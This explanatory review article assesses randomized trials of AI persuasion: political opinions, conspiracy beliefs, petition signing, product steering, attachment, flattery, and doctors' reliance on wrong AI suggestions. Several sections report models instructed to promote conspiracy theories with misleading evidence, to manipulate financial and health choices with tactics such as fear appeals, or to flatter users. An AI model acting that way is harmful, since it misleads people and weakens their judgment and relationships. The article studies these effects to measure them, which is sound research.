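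The researchers ran a three-week elimination tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best to compete, and 87 took part. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about, had three weeks' notice, and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners earned more for each conversation the closer they came to being as persuasive as the AI. Another 19 persuaders were professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who earned £140 an hour. The listeners did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI, and a comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

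The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. It beat the tournament winners by 5.6 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6 (confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Because these averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. Of the 318 estimates (debaters who later received coaching have two each), only three were significantly above the AI's average (p < 0.05, one-sided). Chance alone would produce about 16 such results if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

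Coaching helped the debaters little, if at all. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions in which they could practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an estimated gain of 1.0 point over their earlier performance, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

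Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies made much more difference. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

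The result therefore applies to typed conversations between strangers, where an AI can deliver far more material than a person can. It doesn't show whether an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or relative talking in person. The study also disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, so the human persuaders couldn't use prepared answers the way a real campaign would.

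### Why AI and human persuaders can tie

It would be easy to misread that 0.0 as evidence that neither side persuaded anyone. In fact the coached debaters and the slowed-down AI each moved opinions by nearly 10 points compared with the people who had an unrelated chat. The shared part drops out when one effect is subtracted from the other:

$$(\text{AI} - \text{no persuasion}) - (\text{human} - \text{no persuasion}) = \text{AI} - \text{human}$$

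The same thing happens in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials. A 2023 meta-analysis by Guanxiong Huang and Sai Wang examined whether AI is more persuasive than humans. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues cites it for the finding that early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people. A pooled difference near zero could mean that both had no effect, that both had a large one, or anything in between. To find out which, a reader needs trials that also include people who received no persuasive message.

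Pooling trials can also cancel out real differences. Suppose an AI beats casual online workers by 8 points in one trial and loses to experienced writers by 8 in another. The average difference is zero, which is wrong for both trials. The 2026 experiments alone produced differences from 0.0 to 8.2 points, depending on who the opponents were and whether the AI had to type at human speed. A meta-analysis that mixes old and new models, or written messages and conversations, could report almost any average in that range or below it, so the spread between trials is more informative than the average.

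Huang and Wang's 2023 result also predates the models in the 2026 experiments, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and stronger models have come out since. For a trial today of text conversations without limits on length or speed, I would not start by assuming no difference between AI and humans.

Comparing two persuaders also takes a larger trial than comparing one persuader with no persuasion. The AI's advantage over the debaters was a little over a third of its total effect, so detecting that advantage as reliably as the total effect takes about eight times as many participants.

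### How much remains later

Researchers usually ask for opinions within minutes of the conversation, when any effect is likely to be largest. Three of the projects asked participants again later.

In the first of the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after a month. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o and returned, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, depending on the set of conversations.

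The 2026 follow-up had a longer delay, with 2,782 people rating the same policies again 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero and left the AI 1.5 points ahead. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered this follow-up in advance, but they found no sign that people who had talked to an AI were more or less likely to return than those who had talked to a human.

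Opinions don't seem to drift back at a steady rate. If about 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, about 1% would be left after five months, but the 2026 follow-up found about 14% after a typical delay of ten months. A quick early loss followed by a slower one would fit both results. However, the two projects used different models and different people, so comparing them doesn't measure how an effect fades over time.

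The American election result is harder to interpret. More than a month after the conversations, 84% of the participants answered again. Lin and colleagues measured how much of each person's immediate change remained and found that about a third did. If everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original view, the figure would be about a quarter.

This method does not use the random assignment, so someone who changed their mind just from thinking about the election for eight minutes would count as evidence of lasting persuasion, whichever AI they had talked to. In the direct comparison between people who talked to the pro-Harris AI and people who talked to the pro-Trump AI, about 26% of the original gap remained. That is roughly 0.75 points, and it was not statistically significant. A gap that small would have been less than two standard errors from zero even if it had been measured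 as precisely as the original gap.

Lin and colleagues defend their approach with simulations in which the direct comparison often failed to detect real persistence, which is a fair point about statistical power. However, the AI caused every immediate change of opinion in the simulations by design, so they can't show how much of the real change it caused. One direct comparison did find a lasting difference. The gap in intended votes for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.5, although the gap for Trump had vanished. "About a third persists" is a reasonable estimate for the American trial, but the randomized evidence for it is weak.

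A trial with a follow-up needs to recruit more people from the start because the effect decays. With an SD of 25 points and no adjustment for earlier opinions, a trial needs about 220 people for 80% power to detect an effect of 9.4 points. To detect an effect of 1.9 points at follow-up, it needs about 5,400 people, all of whom have to come back.

### Larger than advertising, but under favorable conditions

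Researchers disagree about whether these effects are large. Those who call them large compare them with the effects of political advertising. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of advertisements on vote choice at less than one percentage point and conclude that AI persuasion operates "on a different scale". Myers and Rosenbluth reported that a brief conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent presidential elections.

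The evidence supports the direction of this comparison well, but the multiple depends on whether the outcome is a rating or a share of votes. In the American trial, the share intending to vote for the AI's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. Both rises are larger than Vargiu and Nai's estimate for an advertisement, but not on a wholly different scale. The Canadian rises of 5.0 and 7.2 percentage points fit that description better.

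Conversation is also only part of the reason for the large effects. In the British experiments, a 200-word written message, which takes about a minute to read, moved opinions by 6.1 to 6.9 points, about two thirds as much as a conversation with the same model. So most of the gap between these results and the usual figure for advertisements appears even without a conversation. Some of the gap must come from the setting, in which people were paid to read an argument about a policy and gave their opinion immediately afterwards. Trials of advertisements often concern famous candidates.

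People who doubt that the effects matter much object mainly that the trials paid participants for their attention. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told the New York Times that outside an experiment it will be very hard to get people to engage with these chatbots at all. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same concern in both of their papers. The conversations in the 2026 policy experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid. A referee of the American trial added that people who agree to talk to a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than people who would refuse.

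Participants may also have changed their answers out of politeness. Nature Asia notes that people in the election trials knew the AI would try to persuade them, and some may have moved their rating a little because they thought the researchers expected it. Another referee worried about supporters who move from 100 to 98 without really changing their minds. Some people did say they would vote differently, which partly addresses this concern. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect still present months later is hard to explain as politeness. I agree, but their argument covers only the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 could have been real persuasion that wore off, or partly an artifact of asking so soon after the conversation.

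The results support the fairly strong claim that a text conversation with a well-instructed AI changes people's opinion of a policy by several points on average, which is more than a skilled human would achieve in the same chat. They support a weaker claim about how long the change lasts, because most of it is gone within a year and the longest follow-up covered only policy opinions. They do not support the claim that chatbots can swing a national election, because none of these trials measured votes cast and the effect on a whole electorate depends on how many people have the conversation. If one voter in a hundred had it, and each moved by 10 points, the average across all voters would move by a tenth of a point.

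## The effect to expect on conspiracy beliefs and on what people do

AI can have larger effects on people than those found in the political trials. When an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that people believed, their average confidence in it fell by 11 to 17 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. A shopping assistant raised the share who chose a sponsored book from 22% to 61%. The size of these effects depends on the AI, on whom the researchers recruited, and on what the comparison group saw.

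### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Many psychologists thought that evidence could do little to change conspiracy believers' minds, because the theories give them a sense of control or belonging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because their evidence was too general. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each participant then talked with the AI for about eight minutes. The AI tried to refute that person's evidence or, in the comparison group, discussed a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rated their statement again.

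In the first experiment, the AI's arguments lowered belief by 16.8 points compared with the neutral chat (confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), a d of 1.15. In the second, the effect was 12.3 points and d was 0.79. In a smaller study of survey-takers who tend to pay less attention, the effect was 11.0 points and d was 0.53.

The effect on conspiracy beliefs also lasted. Costello and colleagues questioned people from their first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change. Even if everyone who did not return had gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. In the British policy experiments, less than half of the effect remained after a month.

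In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which *Science* published later, Phelan wrote that some of the paper's values were hard to reproduce from the public data and that the analysis had applied the screening rules inconsistently. In September 2026 the researchers posted corrected data with slightly fewer participants, which still show a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. The point estimates above come from the original paper, so their decimals deserve little weight.

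The standardized effects need more caution than the drops in points. A d of 1.15 is three times the 0.38 estimated for British policy opinions, but the shift in points is less than twice as large. The rest of the difference comes from a smaller SD. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who rated their theory below 50, which limited the initial ratings to the upper half of the scale and left an SD of about 15. With the SD of 25 from the drinks-tax example, a drop of 16.8 points would be a d of 0.67.

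*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) replicated the effect with GPT-5.2 and 903 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 14.6 points among those who heard arguments against their theory, and by 1.4 points among those who chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. A small drop in the second group is normal when researchers recruit people for their extreme answers. The difference between the groups gives a d of 0.88.

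In another experiment, with 1,290 believers, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The ordinary version lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. That AI still told people their theory was false, so the drop should have been about as large as in the ordinary version if participants were lowering their ratings mainly to please the researchers. Halving the length of the replies, presenting the conversation as a debate or announcing the AI's aim beforehand made no detectable difference. However, each of these comparisons had 80% power only for differences of 6 to 7 points, more than half of the full effect.

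The researchers also tried a single tailored message, which had an estimated 79% of a conversation's effect, so tailoring probably matters more than dialogue. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis in which effects were larger when the arguments addressed the exact belief the questionnaire measured. The 2024 results fit this pattern, since belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by only about 3 points after the same conversations.

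### Talking people into one

An AI can also use apparent evidence to promote a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for it or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safety training raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. These are changes from before to after the conversation, because the experiment had no group without persuasion. The randomized comparison is between the two groups, whose changes differed by nearly 26 points.

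The averages don't show that large changes were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. About 16% of them moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. A second AI conversation that corrected the false arguments reversed their effect, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and told people that the AI had misled them. Someone who sees a false argument online may wait much longer for a correction, or never see one.

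Guardrails made a large difference. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points, but only by 4.6 in a separate experiment that instructed it to use accurate arguments. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points because it usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Researchers therefore have to check what the model argued, because a model's failure to argue for the theory could otherwise be mistaken for people's resistance to persuasion.

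In the same experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the proportion of people willing to post in its favor by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that proportion by less than 9 percentage points with every model, even though three of the four models had raised belief in the theory about as much as they had lowered it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe. The posts were mock posts, so the experiment did not measure real sharing.

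### Signing, giving and clicking

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured real actions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They assigned each of 8,000 British adults one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, pig farming and voting reform. Most participants talked to an AI that tried to get them to sign, and about a fifth talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone could then sign their petition, which required opening a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organization behind it.

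The persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition and 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the organization rather than switch it to another charity. It had smaller effects on more demanding actions. On average, people gave 8 pence more from their own bonus and made 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that earned the organization 3 pence per click, up to 100 clicks. The difference in clicks was no longer significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

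A second experiment, with 9,950 responses, tested eight strategies for getting people to act, such as asking them to plan when they would sign a petition or to imagine regretting it if they didn't. On average, the strategies raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 SD because the SD of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 50 percentage points. They raised support for the petition by only 0.15 SD.

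Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that changed the most minds also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, they compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, and the correlation between a combination's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

These correlations are weak evidence on their own because they compare a handful of conditions rather than thousands of people. The data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it raised signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the AI combine all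 the other strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

The reason seems to be that the conversations affected different people differently. Attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Someone who already wants to scrap nuclear weapons can sign a petition about them without changing their mind; they only have to get around to it. A trial that recruited only such people might find almost no change in attitudes and a large rise in signatures.

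A small effect on attitudes therefore doesn't mean that the effect on behavior will be small. The American election trial moved preferences by only a point or two, but a similar AI could still have a larger effect on donations or turnout among people who had already picked a side. The petition result doesn't show that it would, because the petition was one click away and the researchers were paying people to take part.

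### Investments, supplements and books

Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India to test whether AI could manipulate people's choices (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants chose between two fictitious investment funds, chose between two fictitious food supplements, or gave their view on a public policy. One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to steer them toward one side using manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. A second group talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The comparison group read cards that favored one side.

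The results for the cards and for the AI with manipulative instructions were:

| Outcome | Cards (%) | AI (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved much further toward the fund they already preferred | 17 | 49 | 32 |
| Switched to the other fund | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| Staked a small bonus on their investment plan | 52 | 62 | 10 |
| Moved much further toward the supplement they already preferred | 58 | 59 | 1 |
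| Switched to the other supplement | 46 | 55 | 9 |
| Gave up part of a bonus to try the supplement | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 40 | 7 |
| Gave up part of a bonus for a political cause | 12 | 15 | 3 |

Each percentage for moving further or switching is out of only those people whose initial preference made that change possible. The two 1-point differences and the 3-point difference were not statistically significant.

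The AI seems far more dangerous with investments than with supplements partly because of the cards. After talking to the AI, 49% of people moved much further toward their preferred fund and 59% toward their preferred supplement, but the effect was smaller for supplements because the cards alone had already moved 58%. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the supplement cards, which looked like customer reviews, may have been unusually convincing. They also note that the model was more repetitive and less engaging on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

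The choice of comparison group may also help explain why the petition effect here was 7 percentage points rather than the 12.8 or 19.7 that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their comparison group heard no case for signing, while DeepMind's had read arguments on the cards. The petitions also differed, so this explanation is tentative.

The instruction to manipulate raised the share of the model's replies that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3% in the policy studies, but most outcomes were about the same with or without it. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

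The largest effect on a choice was in a shopping trial. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book, and 20% would have picked a sponsored one by chance. The share who did so was 22.4% when sponsored books appeared in search results, 26.8% when they appeared in a chat, and 61.2% when the chat assistant actively promoted them. Even so, the condition and the AI model together explained only 11% of the variation in who chose a sponsored book.

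Some trials include an AI persuader without measuring its effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an AI asked people for money or recommended a hotel. All participants met the persuader, but only some, chosen at random, first received a lesson on how language models work. The lesson cut the odds of being persuaded by an estimated 42%, but with 274 participants the confidence interval ran from 4% to 65%. The trial can't show how many people would have paid or chosen the same hotel without the AI.

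### When to expect a larger effect

The larger effects tend to come from trials in which the AI could dispute a specific factual claim, or in which people had little reason to refuse. Evidence can contradict the claims in a chemtrail theory, whereas a preference for one presidential candidate may rest on party loyalty and years of impressions. Few people are loyal to an investment fund they have just heard of, and signing a petition is free and takes a minute.

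These explanations are uncertain because the trials differ in many ways at once. Randomized comparisons directly support only the role of evidence, and only for beliefs, not for signing. Strong prior commitment does not prevent persuasion. Believers in the 2026 replication began with an average belief of 81 out of 100. The AI lowered belief by 9.8 points among those who considered their theory very important to their worldview, and by 14.7 points among the rest.

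Smaller trials can detect larger effects. A trial of about 45 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 22% and 61% in the book experiment. But with five people per group, which would usually be enough to detect the contrast among Vaid's AI agents, that chance would be only about 14%.

A trial would need about 80 believers to detect a 13-point drop in conspiracy belief, allowing for the wider spread of ratings after the conversation. It would have to recruit more people than that, because only about a third of those who entered the larger of the two 2026 experiments passed its screening.

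The 12.8-percentage-point rise in petition signing is harder to measure. If about half of the participants sign, a trial needs roughly 470 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With 110 people, the median size of the uplift studies described earlier, the chance is only 27%, and even if the trial measured a rise of exactly 12.8 points, its confidence interval would run from about −6 to 31 points. A trial would need about 1,500 people to narrow that interval to 5 points either side of the estimate.

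## The effect to expect on reliance, learning and well-being

In trials lasting up to a month, AI conversations had little or no effect on general well-being. They had larger effects on how attached people became to the AI, and flattering replies made people noticeably surer that they were right. The largest differences appear when researchers deliberately give professionals wrong AI suggestions, or score students while the AI is still helping them. These differences are real but easy to mistake for the effects of ordinary use.

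### Well-being and attachment

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran two of the largest trials. The first, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a problem with their health, career or relationships, or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the advice group scored about 0.02 SD lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being (95% interval for the difference −0.07 to 0.04). Immediately after the conversation, the advice group had scored about 0.09 SD lower (−0.15 to −0.03), so people felt slightly worse for a short time after talking about a problem than after talking about a hobby.

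The advice had more effect on what people said they did. About 76% of those who discussed a problem later reported following the AI's advice, but 60% of the hobby group also reported following advice from their conversation, so the treatment effect is 16 percentage points (10 to 22).

The second trial lasted four weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations so that some participants talked to a warmer AI that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in them, while others talked to a colder, more formal one. At the end, emotional health differed between the warm and cold groups by 0.00 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which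 rules out even a d of 0.1 in either direction. People assigned to discuss emotional subjects did slightly worse than people assigned to discuss politics (−0.06 SD, −0.11 to −0.01).

Attachment did increase among people who talked to the warm AI. They were 6 points sadder on a 0 to 100 scale when their conversations ended, and their wish for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher (3.2 to 8.5). However, people rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

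Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants grew more attached to the AI while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependence. Random fluctuations alone could produce a share that large, because they could put a quarter of people in each of the four combinations of two ratings rising or falling. In the more informative randomized comparison, about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to the warm AI instead of the cold one. The evidence for this difference is modest, since the p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.05 in the usual two-sided test.

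Both trials compared one kind of AI conversation with another, so they cannot show whether people would have been better off without AI. Three smaller trials offer some evidence on that. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 296 new students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. The AI reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Only texting a student helped, lowering loneliness by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

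*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using Replika, a companion app, with playing daily word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same trial, which found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among 183 people over 21 days. This is much weaker evidence of no effect than the narrow interval from Kirk and colleagues, because a trial with 183 people in two groups has 80% power only for a d of about 0.4 or more, unless researchers adjust for people's initial answers.

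A purpose-built chatbot may do better. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session reduced distress in a randomized trial with a seven-day follow-up. But the comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so some of the benefit could have come from spending time on the problem or expecting to feel better.

### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a group that did not use the chatbot,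 the researchers could not separate an effect of ChatGPT from, say, the end of the holidays.

The differences between the randomized groups were tiny. On a scale from 1 to 4, people with the neutral voice ended up 0.04 points less lonely than people with text. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.07 to −0.01 for this difference. The standard deviation of loneliness was 0.77 at the start, so Cohen's d is about 0.05. People assigned to personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, with an interval from about 0.005 to 0.055.

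Fang and colleagues adjusted these estimates for the time each person spent chatting, so even these are not purely randomized comparisons. The expressive voice led people to chat for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. At six minutes a day, for example, the adjustment compares a typical user of the expressive voice with an unusually keen user of text, which brings back the kind of difference that random assignment had removed. Comparing the groups as assigned, regardless of time spent chatting, would have avoided this problem.

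The finding that gets the most attention is that people who chatted longer each day finished the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. Daily use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. One heading in the paper calls this an impact of daily use, while the abstract calls it a correlation. Correlation is the right word because the participants chose how long to chat.

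An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness, and that 200 of 1,000 participants go through a breakup during the trial. Their loneliness rises by half a point, and they start chatting for 15 minutes a day instead of 5. These heavy users would finish half a point lonelier than everyone else. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, would not remove this gap because the breakups came later. If chatting actually lowered the heavy users' loneliness by 0.2 points, they would still finish 0.3 points lonelier than everyone else, and the chatbot would appear harmful.

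The correlation could also reflect real harm. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to two groups, ask one to chat for 5 minutes a day and the other for 30, then compare the groups, including the people who didn't comply.

The study by Luettgau and colleagues gives a real example of how the same error can arise. People who followed the AI's advice about their problems improved by 0.11 more on the well-being measure than people who did not. This difference doesn't show that the advice helped, because in the hobby group the people who followed advice improved by 0.17 more than those who did not. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated, or more inclined to tell researchers that things are going well.

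Changes over time need the same caution. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They concluded that people's growing sense of closeness to the AI came mainly from repeated exposure, not personalization. They randomized personalization but gave everyone the same five days of exposure, so the conclusion about exposure rests on a before-and-after comparison.

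### Flattery

AI models often tell people that they acted well when most other people would disagree. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what this does to people's judgment in three randomized experiments. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight turns. Everyone then rated how right they were and how willing they would be to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects of flattery, in points on a 1 to 7 scale, were:

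| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

These effects are large for a single exchange, but they are smaller in the most realistic experiment, where the intervals imply a d of roughly 0.6 for feeling right and 0.3 for willingness to repair. People know far more about their own quarrels than about imagined ones, so an AI's opinion can influence their judgment less.

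In the imagined conflicts, the comparison group read a reply that agreed with the forum's verdict, so the measured effect is the difference between being told "you were right" and being told "you were wrong". Because someone who read neither reply might have ended up anywhere in between, the experiments show that an AI's verdict can sway people, but not how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism.

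A longer trial used a neutral AI to avoid this problem. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. This difference is a d of 0.20, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.35 given about 340 people in each group. Flattery also narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to ask the AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family (d = 0.19).

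Those results deserve some caution, because only one of the four primary outcomes, the shift toward asking the AI, showed a clear effect. Flattery did not detectably change how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility or their opinion of themselves. People also did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, and they had chosen dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery is likely to matter most. A small effect on social satisfaction after three weeks is plausible, but another trial needs to confirm it.

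### Professionals given wrong suggestions

Experiments with wrong AI suggestions produce some of the largest effects in this field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. These figures compare mammograms read by the same people, not groups with and without AI.

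A randomized trial in Pakistan found the same tendency among doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14.0 percentage points lower (8.3 to 19.7) than the rest, whose recommendations had no planted errors. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

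Trials of ordinary AI use show no effects this large. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnosis compared with conventional resources alone. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw ordinary model output scored 5.0 points higher than a comparison group (interval −1.8 to 11.8).

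The results are compatible because they answer different questions. Planted errors measure what happens when the AI is wrong, which is an error-conditional effect. The overall effect also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much it helps when it is right. If $e$ is the share of suggestions that are wrong, then:

$$\text{overall effect} = (1 - e) \times \text{gain when right} - e \times \text{loss when wrong}$$

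Take the inexperienced mammogram readers, and assume that they would rate 70% of mammograms correctly on their own. A right suggestion then gains them 10 points and a wrong one costs them 50. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the later part of the experiment, the AI lowers their accuracy by 8 points:

$$0.70 \times 10 - 0.30 \times 50 = -8$$

With 2% wrong, it raises their accuracy by almost 9 points:

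$$0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 50 = 8.8$$

The first AI makes these readers worse off and the second makes them better off, even though they are equally prone to follow wrong suggestions from both. They break even when an AI is wrong about 17% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same when the error rate changes, which is doubtful. People who rarely see a mistake may stop checking, so each mistake could do more damage. But a real AI's mistakes could do less damage than ones planted by researchers, because many of them may be on hard cases that the doctor would have got wrong anyway, whereas researchers can plant errors in easy cases.

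A study with real AI errors shows both effects. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study was not randomized, so part of the gain may come from seeing the question a second time.

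In 48 of those decisions the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of them, or 35%. Such cases made up only 6.5% of all decisions, so these changes lowered overall accuracy by only 2.3 points (6.5% × 35%). In another 23% of decisions the physician was wrong and the AI was right, and the physicians switched to the right answer 64% of the time, which added about 15 points. Six other changes from right to wrong account for the rest of the difference.

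The physicians were most likely to give up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 such cases, but in only 2 of the 25 cases in which they did not think a citation supported it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign citations at random, and physicians who were already convinced by the answer may have judged its sources more favorably.

### Learning

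AI can improve people's work without teaching them anything. To measure learning, a trial therefore has to test people again after taking the AI away and compare them with people who never had it.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in total, to practice mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. These percentages are relative, so if the comparison group averaged 60 out of 100, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. The tutor largely removed this harm, but students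 who had used it did no better on the exam than those who had practiced without AI.

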